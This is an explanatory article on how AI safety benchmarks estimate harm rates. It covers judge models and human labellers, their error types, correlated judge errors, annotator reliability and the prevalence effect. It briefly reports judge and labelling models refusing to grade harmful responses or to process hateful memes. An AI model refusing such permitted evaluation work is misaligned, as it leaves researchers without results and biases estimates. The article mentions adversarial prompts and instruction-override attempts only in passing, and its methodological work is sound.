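# Human and automatic labels in AI safety data: what benchmarks can conclude when few items are checked by people

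## Harm rates and the labels behind them

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does something harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, describe its two parts as a curated dataset and a scoring metric. The dataset is usually a list of prompts, such as a user might type to a chatbot. Testers send each prompt to the system, decide which responses count as harmful, and report what share of all responses they make up. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on such a pass-or-fail proportion, typically with no margin of error.

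Labelling by people is slow and expensive, so a second AI model, called the judge, now does most of it. The judge may be a general chat model with written instructions or a classifier trained for the task. Both kinds make mistakes, so the reported harm rate combines the system's behaviour with the judge's errors. When harm is rare, those errors can account for most of the reported rate.

### From prompts to a percentage

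*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark starts from a written standard that defines 12 categories of hazard and gives guidance on which responses violate it. The chatbot under test receives prompts in those categories. A group of specially trained models then labels each response as violating or not, and a formula turns the labels into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. People rate "a small percentage of responses" to check the labelling models.

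*HELM Safety*, a 2024 Stanford project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks. On four of the five, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each scored every response. The researchers took the mean of the two scores, then averaged across benchmarks. They chose these judges partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to grade harmful text. When they tried it on one weak model's answers to HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behaviour, it returned a usable verdict on only 72.8% of the answers, and the missing verdicts would tend to be for the most harmful ones.

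Harm rates go by several names. Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response labelled harmful, but benchmarks calculate it differently. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that some count every successful attack, some count each attack strategy once, and others grade how severe the result was.

Readers want to know the harm rate, which is the true share of items that are harmful under a stated written standard. An item can be a response, a conversation or a user. If one reply is harmful in a single conversation with fifty replies, the harm rate is 2% by response and 100% by conversation. The harm rate also depends on the set of prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports an attack success rate for Olmo-3.1-32B of 0% on 200 English prompts and 13.7%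 on translated variants of them, with the same judge throughout. Neither figure is a general harm rate for Olmo, and neither estimates how often ordinary users encounter harm, since few of them send requests like those in HarmBench.

### Two places where labels enter

Labels can describe either test items or system responses, and papers do not always make clear which they mean. An item label records whether a prompt or stored exchange is harmful, and the dataset's makers assign it once, before any testing. A response label records whether a system's response is harmful, so each system tested needs a new set of response labels.

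*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The prompt is harmful whichever model receives it. If one model declines and offers a safe alternative while another starts listing steps, only the second exchange is harmful.

They sent about 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and kept 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked 1,535 of the responses (3.66%) harmful. The prompt label and the response label agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, about what a coin toss would give. Some of the disagreement arises because two of the sources use "malicious" to mean an attempt to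 override the system's instructions, not a request for something dangerous. Most of the disagreement comes from models that answered malicious prompts safely. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven.

Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. Items with both a human label and a judge label make up the human-checked sample. The reference label is the one the analysis treats as correct, which is the human label or the label that several people settle on. It may still be wrong, since one annotator marked 161 of the pairs harmful and the other marked 103. The judge flagged 163 of the 1,050 pairs, whereas a random sample of that size from the corpus would have contained about 38 flagged pairs. Harmful pairs are therefore much more common in the checked sample than in the corpus, so agreement measured on the sample does not apply to the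 corpus without adjustment.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose an automatic judge has labelled 100,000 responses and people have labelled all of them too. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful (reference label) | Harmless (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Judge does not flag | 200 | 96,800 | 97,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The harm rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1.0%. The flagged rate, the share of items that the judge labels harmful, is 3.0%. A benchmark that reports the flagged rate as the harm rate overstates harm threefold.

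The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that it flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of truly harmless items that it flags, 2,200 of 99,000, or 2.2%. Many papers instead give the specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The judge's precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, 800 of 3,000, or 27%.

The judge wrongly flags only 2.2% of harmless responses, but nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. With so many harmless responses, even a small error rate produces more false flags than a good detection rate produces correct ones. Precision therefore depends on how common harm is as well as on the judge. If half of the responses were harmful, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 97%.

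Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, hides this. The judge in the table is right on 97.6% of items, while a judge that never flags anything is right on 99% and finds no harm. A judge that flags nothing makes one error for every harmful item. Each correct flag removes one of those errors and each false alarm adds one, so a judge that flags items is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are correct.

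Real classifiers can be about as accurate as a system that flags nothing. Mishra and colleagues tested WildGuard, a public safety classifier, on 6,998 of their pairs, of which 3.56% were harmful according to their own judge's labels. Without further training, and when shown the response, WildGuard found 73.5% of the harmful pairs, and 50.1% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy was about 96.4%, the same as flagging nothing, so accuracy does not distinguish this usable detector from a system that finds no harmful pairs. Mishra and colleagues therefore compare classifiers by their performance on the harmful class and give accuracy little weight.

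### Who writes the data

The discussion so far has taken the item labels and prompts as given, but models increasingly produce those too. The main evidence comes from *SafetyPrompts*, in which Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues systematically review 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They report a trend towards fully synthetic data, in which a language model generates every prompt or question. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 (20.6%) are fully synthetic, most of them generated by some version of GPT-3.5.

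People wrote 70 of the 144 datasets (48.6%) by hand, though these people were mostly the dataset papers' own authors. Another 26 datasets expand human-written templates by combination, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 reuse older data in whole or part. The reviewers found very little natural conversation between users and models. Of the 144 datasets, 113 are in English only, and 112 are purely for evaluation. The review covers only public data, but 11 of 16 model releases that reported any safety results relied on undisclosed proprietary datasets.

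The 20.6% is also based on who wrote the prompts. It doesn't measure the share of response labels that come from people, because a benchmark with hand-written prompts can still use a model judge to label every response. Yu and colleagues state more bluntly that the "truth" which safety scores approximate typically comes from an automatic labeller or a model judge.

Synthetic datasets have become much larger since the review closed. Neuwinger and colleagues take a harmful English prompt, replace the dangerous words with slots, translate the resulting template, and have a model fill the slots with new terms, harmful or benign. They turned 2,500 starting prompts into about 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, mostly for training, and another 200 into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. One model writes the prompts, a second validates them, and a third labels the responses of the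 systems being tested.

People checked 440 distinct prompts, roughly one in 4,700. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they saw but only 65% of the benign ones. They called 19% of the benign labels wrong and were unsure about most of the remaining 16%. Any score that counts refusals of benign prompts as mistakes may therefore penalize some reasonable refusals. The raters saw no model answers, so they checked only the prompt labels, not the response labels on which the attack success rates depend.

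Other recent datasets rely on models even more. For *AgentAtlas* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 items in the synthetic set and their "gold" labels, then screened them as one of two judges, alongside a smaller model. If Opus misapplied a category when it wrote and labelled an item, it may well have made the same mistake when screening it, leaving only the smaller model to catch the error. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model generates the test prompts from a single instruction, and a model inspector grades them and rewrites the poor ones.

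Some recent papers rely more on people. *DailySafe* (2026) uses synthetic interactions, but it draws its topics from real conversations between people and chatbots, and human reviewers screen the finished cases. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), annotators at the company Alice.io wrote two sets of prompts, and people then labelled both the prompts and the models' responses. These individual cases give no new percentage to compare with 20.6%, but they do show that a benchmark can now contain hundreds of thousands of items, with people checking a few hundred.

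### 3,000 flags and 400 checks

Such a benchmark might have 100,000 responses from one system. The judge has labeled them all and flagged 3,000, a flagged rate of 3.0%. The budget covers 400 human checks, or 0.4% of the responses.

The earlier table, with a harm rate of 1%, fits these facts. But its two middle columns came from imagined annotators, and in practice we know only the totals on the right. Those totals would be the same if 4,000 responses were harmful and the judge caught 2,900 of them while wrongly flagging 100 of the 96,000 harmless ones. The flagged rate would still be 3.0%, but the harm rate would be 4%. The judge overstates the harm rate threefold in the first case and misses more than a quarter of the harmful responses in the second. More labels from the same judge cannot show which case is true.

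A conventional margin of error does not help either. A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent items, the textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100,000, this runs from 2.9% to 3.1%, a narrow range that excludes both 1% and 4%. The interval is sound for the flagged rate because it accounts for chance in which responses were sampled, but it does not account for the judge's errors.

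*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw rate from an imperfect judge is a biased estimate of the true rate, and that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness each interval covers: the choice of test items, the choice of human-checked items, repeated runs of the judge, or some combination of these.

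It is not obvious which responses the 400 human checks should cover. Checking only flagged responses would quickly distinguish the two cases above, because precision is 27% in one and 97% in the other. But it would not show whether the judge missed 200 harmful responses or 2,000 among the 97,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 400 would include only about 12 flagged responses, and at a harm rate of 1% the annotators should expect to find about four harmful responses in all. The problem is how to estimate the harm rate from so few checks, and how to measure the uncertainty of that estimate.

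## Choosing between experts, crowd workers and models as labellers

The same budget might cover 400 checks or 40,000, depending on who does the labelling. Experts know the hazard from their profession or have trained at length on the written standard. Crowd workers are members of the public hired through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Models usually cost far less than either, often about a hundred times less. But buying more labels reduces only some kinds of error, so a million cheap labels can give a less accurate estimate of the harm rate than a few hundred good ones.

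### What a label costs

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of having people and a model judge whether German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Six Prolific workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about $0.083 per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 per comment. Some comments went to three or six workers, so each human judgement cost closer to $0.05. The workers earned £9 an hour and took about ten seconds per comment in the main round. Neither price includes the work of writing and testing the instructions.

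A commercial model can cost more per item than a crowd worker. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had people and a model mark what German restaurant reviews praised or criticised. Three crowd workers together cost about £0.41 per sentence. Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware was estimated to cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, assuming 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for each. The estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model that they priced but did not run, was about $0.36, roughly two thirds of the price of three workers and twice the price of one. The sentences are short, so most of those tokens must be instructions and examples. A model judge that has to process a long safety standard with every response will be expensive for the same reason.

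The widest price gap comes from a study in which crowd workers wrote captions and explanations for memes rather than harm labels. Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection*, paid about $1,100 for crowd work on 2,000 memes, which took about three minutes each, while models processed all 9,500 for between $3 and $30. To get 70 good workers, the researchers recruited 300 and read their responses by hand, work that per-item prices tend to leave out.

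Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, estimated that one crowd worker would charge about $130 to label 1,000 election posts, compared with $0.05 to $8.97 for six models. Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. The reviewers watched up to a minute of each video and cost $974, while the models cost $25 to $459. The most expensive model was Llama 3.2, which is open-weight but needs costly hardware.

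| Study | Items | Human price per item | Model price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | TikTok comments | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Wang and colleagues | Election posts, five yes-or-no labels each | $0.13 (one worker, estimate) | $0.00005 to $0.009 |
| Donhauser and colleagues | Restaurant review sentences | $0.55 (three workers) | $0.0025 to $0.36 (estimates) |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Memes, with captions and explanations | $0.55 | $0.0003 to $0.003 |
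| Levi and colleagues | Videos | $0.65 (professionals) | $0.02 to $0.31 |

The cost of a human label is mostly the annotator's hourly wage multiplied by reading time. An annotator on a safety benchmark has to read a prompt and a full response and compare them with a written standard, so $0.083 is probably too low for that work. Specialists cost more. If a chemist charges $100 an hour and needs six minutes per response, 100 labels cost $1,000.

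### Errors that average out and errors that do not

At the TikTok prices, $1,000 buys about 12,000 human labels or a million model labels. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% and the human labels are all correct. The only error left is random error from which responses were sampled, and the textbook 95% interval is 2% plus or minus 0.25 percentage points. Random error is as likely to push the estimate up as down. It shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many labels.

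Suppose that the judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million responses, it correctly flags 20,000 and wrongly flags 9,800 of the other 980,000. The flagged rate is 2.98%, with a margin of error of 0.03 points, but the true rate is 2%. Labelling more responses would not remove this error of about one point, because it is systematic, meaning that it pushes the estimate in the same direction every time.

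Estimating this harm rate from about 200 correct human labels, which cost $17, gives a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of one percentage point. This is roughly as accurate as using the million model labels. The model labels are still far more useful for finding examples of harm.

With harm rate *p*, the judge's systematic error is

false positive rate × (1 − *p*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *p*.

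False alarms and missed harms can cancel out in the estimated harm rate. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge with a 1% false positive rate and 51% sensitivity produces an almost exactly correct estimate, even though it misses about half of the harmful responses and about half of its flags are wrong. With the same error rates, its estimate would be wrong for a system with a different harm rate.

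People make careless mistakes too, and these do not average out when harm is rare. If an annotator mislabels a random 1% of 10,000 responses, of which 2% are harmful, about 98 harmless responses will be marked harmful and only two harmful ones will be marked harmless. The estimated harm rate then rises by nearly one percentage point. Labelling more responses does not correct this, but a majority vote among three annotators removes nearly all of the error if their mistakes are independent, because at least two of them will mislabel the same response only about three times in 10,000. This triples the price per response, so $1,000 covers about 4,000 responses, with a margin of error of 0.43 percentage points.

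Voting works only if the annotators make different mistakes. In Donhauser and colleagues' study, two students misread the instructions and marked every aspect that a review did not mention as "neutral". If all three annotators on a batch had read the instructions that way, voting would not have removed the mistake.

Models are especially prone to shared mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues tried four set-ups, using two models with different instructions or reasoning settings, and all four marked comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. Too few comments were on this topic to affect the overall scores much, but any of the four set-ups would badly inflate the harm rate in a benchmark about border policy.

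Wording can have a similar effect. The researchers normally asked GPT-5.2 two questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. It labelled 21.8% of the comments hostile. When asked a single overall question instead, it labelled 30.2% of the same comments hostile. The difference is 8.4 percentage points, while the sampling margin on that many comments is about half a point.

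### How the three kinds of labeller compare

*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) describes a dataset of 19,422 YouTube videos labelled by experts, crowd workers and a model. The "domain experts" were ten communication students trained on a written list of harms. Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk earned $2 for 25 videos, and three of them labelled each video. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, labelled each video three times from still frames and text. The students called 78% of the videos harmful, the crowd majority 65% and the model 54%. These figures don't estimate the share of YouTube videos that are harmful, because the researchers sought out harmful videos.

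In a companion paper, *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) took the students' labels as the reference. The crowd and the model were each right on 66% of videos, but they made opposite mistakes:

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 74.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.1% | 25.1% |

The crowd workers flagged harmless videos almost as often as harmful ones, so their labels were of little use for identifying which videos were harmful. Labelling every video harmful would have been correct about 82% of the time. The model missed more harmful videos than the crowd did, but it was better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

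This poor result comes from one crowd, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that low pay may be part of the reason. Hakimi and colleagues screened their six workers with a qualification test and labelled the comments in their reference set by majority vote. When an expert relabelled 120 of those comments without seeing the votes, the expert's labels matched the majority's on 88.3%. Crowd workers are people hired in a particular way, and the quality of their labels depends on screening, pay and instructions.

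Professional reviewers did much better than models in the video study by Levi and colleagues, who work for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of screening to advertisers. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for the models. F1 is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. However, the comparison favours the reviewers, because a senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their work, while the models had to match labels the reviewers had produced. The more useful finding may be that GPT-4o's performance varied widely by hazard. It found 92% of the videos showing drugs, alcohol or tobacco but only 64% of those showing death, injury or military conflict.

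More recent evidence is more favourable to models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling tasks from political science with 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three PhD students, who were also the researchers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. All but one of the models had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students, and crowd workers' agreement with the students was lower. The researchers conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone.

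That conclusion is reasonable for those tasks, but the students had no training or discussion beforehand, and the researchers note that a trained team would probably agree more. Two labellers can also agree equally often with the reference and still report different harm rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful. A labeller who wrongly flags 50 harmless texts and a labeller who misses 50 harmful ones both agree with the reference on 95% of texts, but the first reports a harm rate of 15% and the second 5%.

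None of these studies labelled chatbot responses, so their error rates don't carry over directly to a judge in a safety benchmark.

### Why agreement among models is not accuracy

Many projects have several models label the same items and treat the consensus label as correct. Wang and colleagues had six models label nearly 98,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election. Three crowd workers also labelled each of 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Agreement here is given as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance, on a similar scale to alpha.

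| | Two models | Two people | One model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.46 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did, but their hate speech labels matched the human majority only weakly to moderately. The human majority may also be wrong, since the workers' labels varied somewhat with their politics. Still, the hate speech labels look much more reliable in the first column than in the last.

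Consensus is strong evidence when labellers err independently, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether models err independently. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

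A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost no accuracy.

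*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, in which ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors tend to be more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Agreement between repeated runs of a single model is even weaker evidence of label quality, because it shows only that the model is consistent. Donhauser and colleagues ran one model five times, and on the simpler of their two tasks the runs agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 97%. Two experts who labelled the test set independently reached 87%. Yet on the harder task, a Llama model scored 71.5% when trained on expert labels and 66.2% when trained on the first model's labels.

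Disagreement among models is more informative than agreement, which does not show that a label is right. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the human coders as on texts where the coders were unanimous. Disagreement among models is therefore a good sign that an item is hard or that the standard is unclear.

### Matching the labeller to the task

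Model labels are often good enough for training data, where volume can make up for some noise. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on either 3,800 human labels ($316) or 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28). When tested against human labels, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels did better for three of the four base models. But this depends on the task. In the restaurant study, expert labels gave the best results for most of the models tested.

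Models also suit large-scale screening, because paying people to read a million responses would cost too much and would expose them to a great deal of disturbing material. However, screening needs a check for refusals. When Meguellati and colleagues asked models to clean up and explain hateful memes, the models often declined or removed the offensive words, which were the evidence of harm.

Reference labels should come from people trained to apply the labelling standard, with more than one person per item where the budget allows. If models supplied the labels, any mistake they shared with the judge would count as correct. Crowd workers can recognise an insult, but specialist hazards need experts. A crowd worker cannot tell whether a set of chemical instructions would work, and taking a vote among three of them does not help. Expert time is expensive, so it is sensible to use a few hours of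 it to label a small reference set and settle disputed cases.

Most projects combine labellers. Often a model with high sensitivity flags anything suspicious and people then decide which flags are right, as Levi and colleagues suggest for video. For the benchmark with 3,000 flags among 100,000 responses, checking every flag would cost about $250 at the TikTok price and nearly $2,000 at the professional video reviewers' price. These checks remove false alarms but don't find the harmful responses that the model failed to flag. With the 200 misses in the earlier table, people who made no mistakes in checking the flags would still report a harm rate of 0.8% instead of 1.0%.

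Nakamura and colleagues instead recommend that people first label a small random sample to find gaps in the written standard. Several models then label more items, and people review those on which the models differ. In their own test, rewriting the instructions to clarify the standard raised agreement among the human coders on one task from 0.27 to 0.64. However, reviewing only disagreements misses the mistakes that all the models share.

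Some teams instead send people the items a classifier is least confident about, which can fail in a similar way. The classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. For those trained on GPT-5.2's labels, the range was 11% to 30%, so a larger share of their mistakes would have skipped human review.

Estimating a harm rate requires human labels for some randomly chosen responses, including ones that every model labelled harmless. Wang and colleagues did this with their 1,000 posts, about 1% of the total. Random checks find few harmful items, but they can reveal a judge's misses as well as its false alarms if the human labels are reliable.

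## How reliable the human labels are

Human labels need checking too, because a few mistakes can change the estimated harm rate substantially. Only about four harmful responses are expected among 400 random checks. An annotator who misses two of them halves the estimate, and one who finds all four but wrongly flags four harmless responses doubles it.

### Unclear standards and missing knowledge

Annotators often disagree because the written standard leaves a question open. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of harm behind eight benchmarks. BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, treats a harmful question with a safe answer as safe. ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, has one label for toxic content and another for attempts to trick the chatbot. If a user tries this and the chatbot refuses, two careful annotators can give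 the exchange opposite labels unless the standard specifies whether it covers prompts or responses.

A standard also has to specify what annotators should know about the user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators rated financial and health advice from three chatbots. Those who did not know the user's circumstances gave the same responses significantly higher safety ratings than those who did. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) placed harmful-looking requests in safe and unsafe contexts and found that the context substantially changed people's judgements.

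Even a clear standard can be strict or lenient. ASSEBench, a set of records of AI agents at work, has a strict and a lenient human label for each of 1,476 safety items. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), the two labels differ on about 10% of the items. If the strict label is "harmful" in all of these cases, the harm rates under the strict and lenient labels differ by about 10 percentage points, even if no annotator made a mistake.

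Some labels also require specialist knowledge. One HarmBench response listed precursors and steps for making fentanyl, yet its original label was "safe". Under the standard that Suleymanov and colleagues applied, a labeler must judge whether such text materially exceeds common knowledge, which requires expertise in chemistry.

Training and early checks prevent some of these mistakes. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, hired a professional team to label conversations for their GuardZoo benchmark. Annotators studied the labeling standard, did trial labeling and had to pass an exam. The researchers reviewed the first batch of 200 conversations themselves, returned poor work for revision, and then inspected random samples every day. These steps make labels more consistent, but they cannot correct the researchers' own mistakes.

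### Seeing an answer first

People who see a label before choosing their own may accept it too easily. For *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.4 wrote an audit sheet to guide the human reviewers. Reviewers who start from this sheet may overlook whatever GPT-5.4 overlooked. The three reviewers for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) had no such help, and they each labelled the same 400 randomly chosen items before seeing the models' judgements or one another's answers.

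*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides data on both reviewing existing labels and labelling independently. The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using tools, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has three finer labels, for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Reviewers checked every record with its existing labels in view. In a separate study, three annotators independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records.

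| Finer label | Reviewers changed the existing label | Independent annotators chose a different label from the final one |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 13% | 15% |
| Way the agent failed | 13% | 33% |
| Resulting harm | 7% | 15% |

Part of the gap may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The gap may also arise because several categories can fit the same record, which gives a reviewer little reason to replace a defensible label. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but under either one, the share of labels that reviewers change is a poor guide to how often people would disagree if they labeled the records independently.

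### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using images of white blood cells, some of which were cancerous "blast" cells.

They first reanalysed laboratory data from students who knew how common blast cells were in each block of images. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking the majority answer of seven students made the miss rate higher still. Voting improves accuracy only if a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If three voters are each right with probability *p*, independently, their majority is right with probability

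*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Two thirds of the images came from a set that needed labels, and 20% of that set showed blast cells. The rest were feedback items, for which the app showed the correct answer after each response. The researchers randomly split users into four groups. Blast cells made up 20% of the feedback items for two groups and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

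When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blast cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled set and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blast cells but wrongly flagged more of the others. The higher share in the feedback had made them answer "blast" more readily, although the mix of images they were labelling had not changed.

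The researchers also combined nine answers per image. In the 20% feedback condition, the yes-or-no majority missed 28% of blast cells, and averaging the stated probabilities missed fewer. They then tried recalibration, which uses items with known answers to adjust stated probabilities until they match how often the target is really present. The formula was

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β,

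where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the adjusted one. The value of β shifts all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme.

In the 20% condition, recalibrating each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%, and averages of nine recalibrated answers still missed about 55%. These averages were systematically too low. In one example, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blast cells, but a 50% cut-off counted them all as negative. A second recalibration, fitted to the group averages, reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. With α = 1 and β = 1.67, for example, this recalibration would turn an average of 36% into 75%, which crosses the cut-off, and an average of 10% into 37%, which does not.

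This affects estimates of how common something is. The true share of blast cells was 20%. The majority vote on yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blast cells and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of other cells, so it would give an estimate between 14% and 17%. The recalibrated labels would give about 21%.

These were cell images, and the targets made up 10% or 20% of them, a much higher share than harm has in many benchmarks. Epping and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ in content moderation. Balanced feedback may also not be worth any extra false alarms when harm is very rare. If 1% of responses are harmful, finding every harmful response that was missed could raise the estimate by at most one percentage point, and a one-point increase in the false-alarm rate would raise it by almost as much. A team that adds known harmful examples to keep its annotators alert should therefore have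 someone else check the responses those annotators flag, and it must leave the added examples out of the estimate. Epping and colleagues similarly recommend separating the feedback items from a monitoring set that keeps the real proportion of targets.

### Why kappa falls when harm is rare

Teams usually measure reliability by how often annotators agree. When harm is rare, raw agreement looks good too easily, since two people who never flag anything agree on every item. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

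kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each flagged the same share of items as they actually did but chose them at random.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 responses are harmful. Two annotators each find 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. On average, their labels would look like this:

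| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 85 | 203 |
| First annotator does not flag | 203 | 9,509 |

They agree on 9,594 responses, or 95.9%. Each flags 288, or 2.88%, so by chance they would both flag 0.0288² of the responses and both leave 0.9712² unflagged, for an expected agreement of 94.4%. Kappa is (0.9594 − 0.9441) / (1 − 0.9441), or about 0.27.

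The same two imaginary annotators would have a much higher kappa on a set where harm is common. Suleymanov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.786 for three annotators who labelled responses to nine kinds of attack. Their accuracy figures imply that about 41% of those responses were harmful. On such a set, the two annotators would agree on only 90% of responses, but their kappa would be about 0.79 because the agreement expected by chance would be 53% instead of 94%.

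The fall in kappa reflects a real problem, although some statisticians treat it as a defect of the formula. At a harm rate of 1%, each annotator makes 198 false alarms and only 90 correct flags, and the second annotator flags only 85 of the 288 items that the first one flags. However, poor annotators and rare harm can produce the same low kappa. Publishing all four counts lets readers tell the two apart more easily.

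Kappa is also unstable when very few items are checked. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one author relabelled 12 to 55 items in each of four tasks without seeing the judge's labels. Raw agreement with the judge ranged from 83% to 100%, but kappa was as low as 0.57. In a sample of 12, changing one label moves raw agreement by about eight percentage points.

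### What 75% agreement implies

Agreement can also give a rough idea of how often annotators are wrong. Suppose that two annotators agree on 75% of items, that every item has a right answer, and that each annotator errs independently at the same rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.75,

which gives *e* = 0.146. Each annotator is wrong about 15% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 6%. On these assumptions, two more annotators remove more than half of the errors.

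Annotators probably don't make errors independently, because they read the same instructions and often have similar backgrounds. Suppose they all get the same 10% of items wrong, perhaps because the standard misleads them, and err independently on the rest. If any two of them agree on 75% of all items, each must be wrong on one sixth of the remaining items. Each annotator is then wrong on 25% of all items, and the majority vote of three annotators is wrong on 17%.

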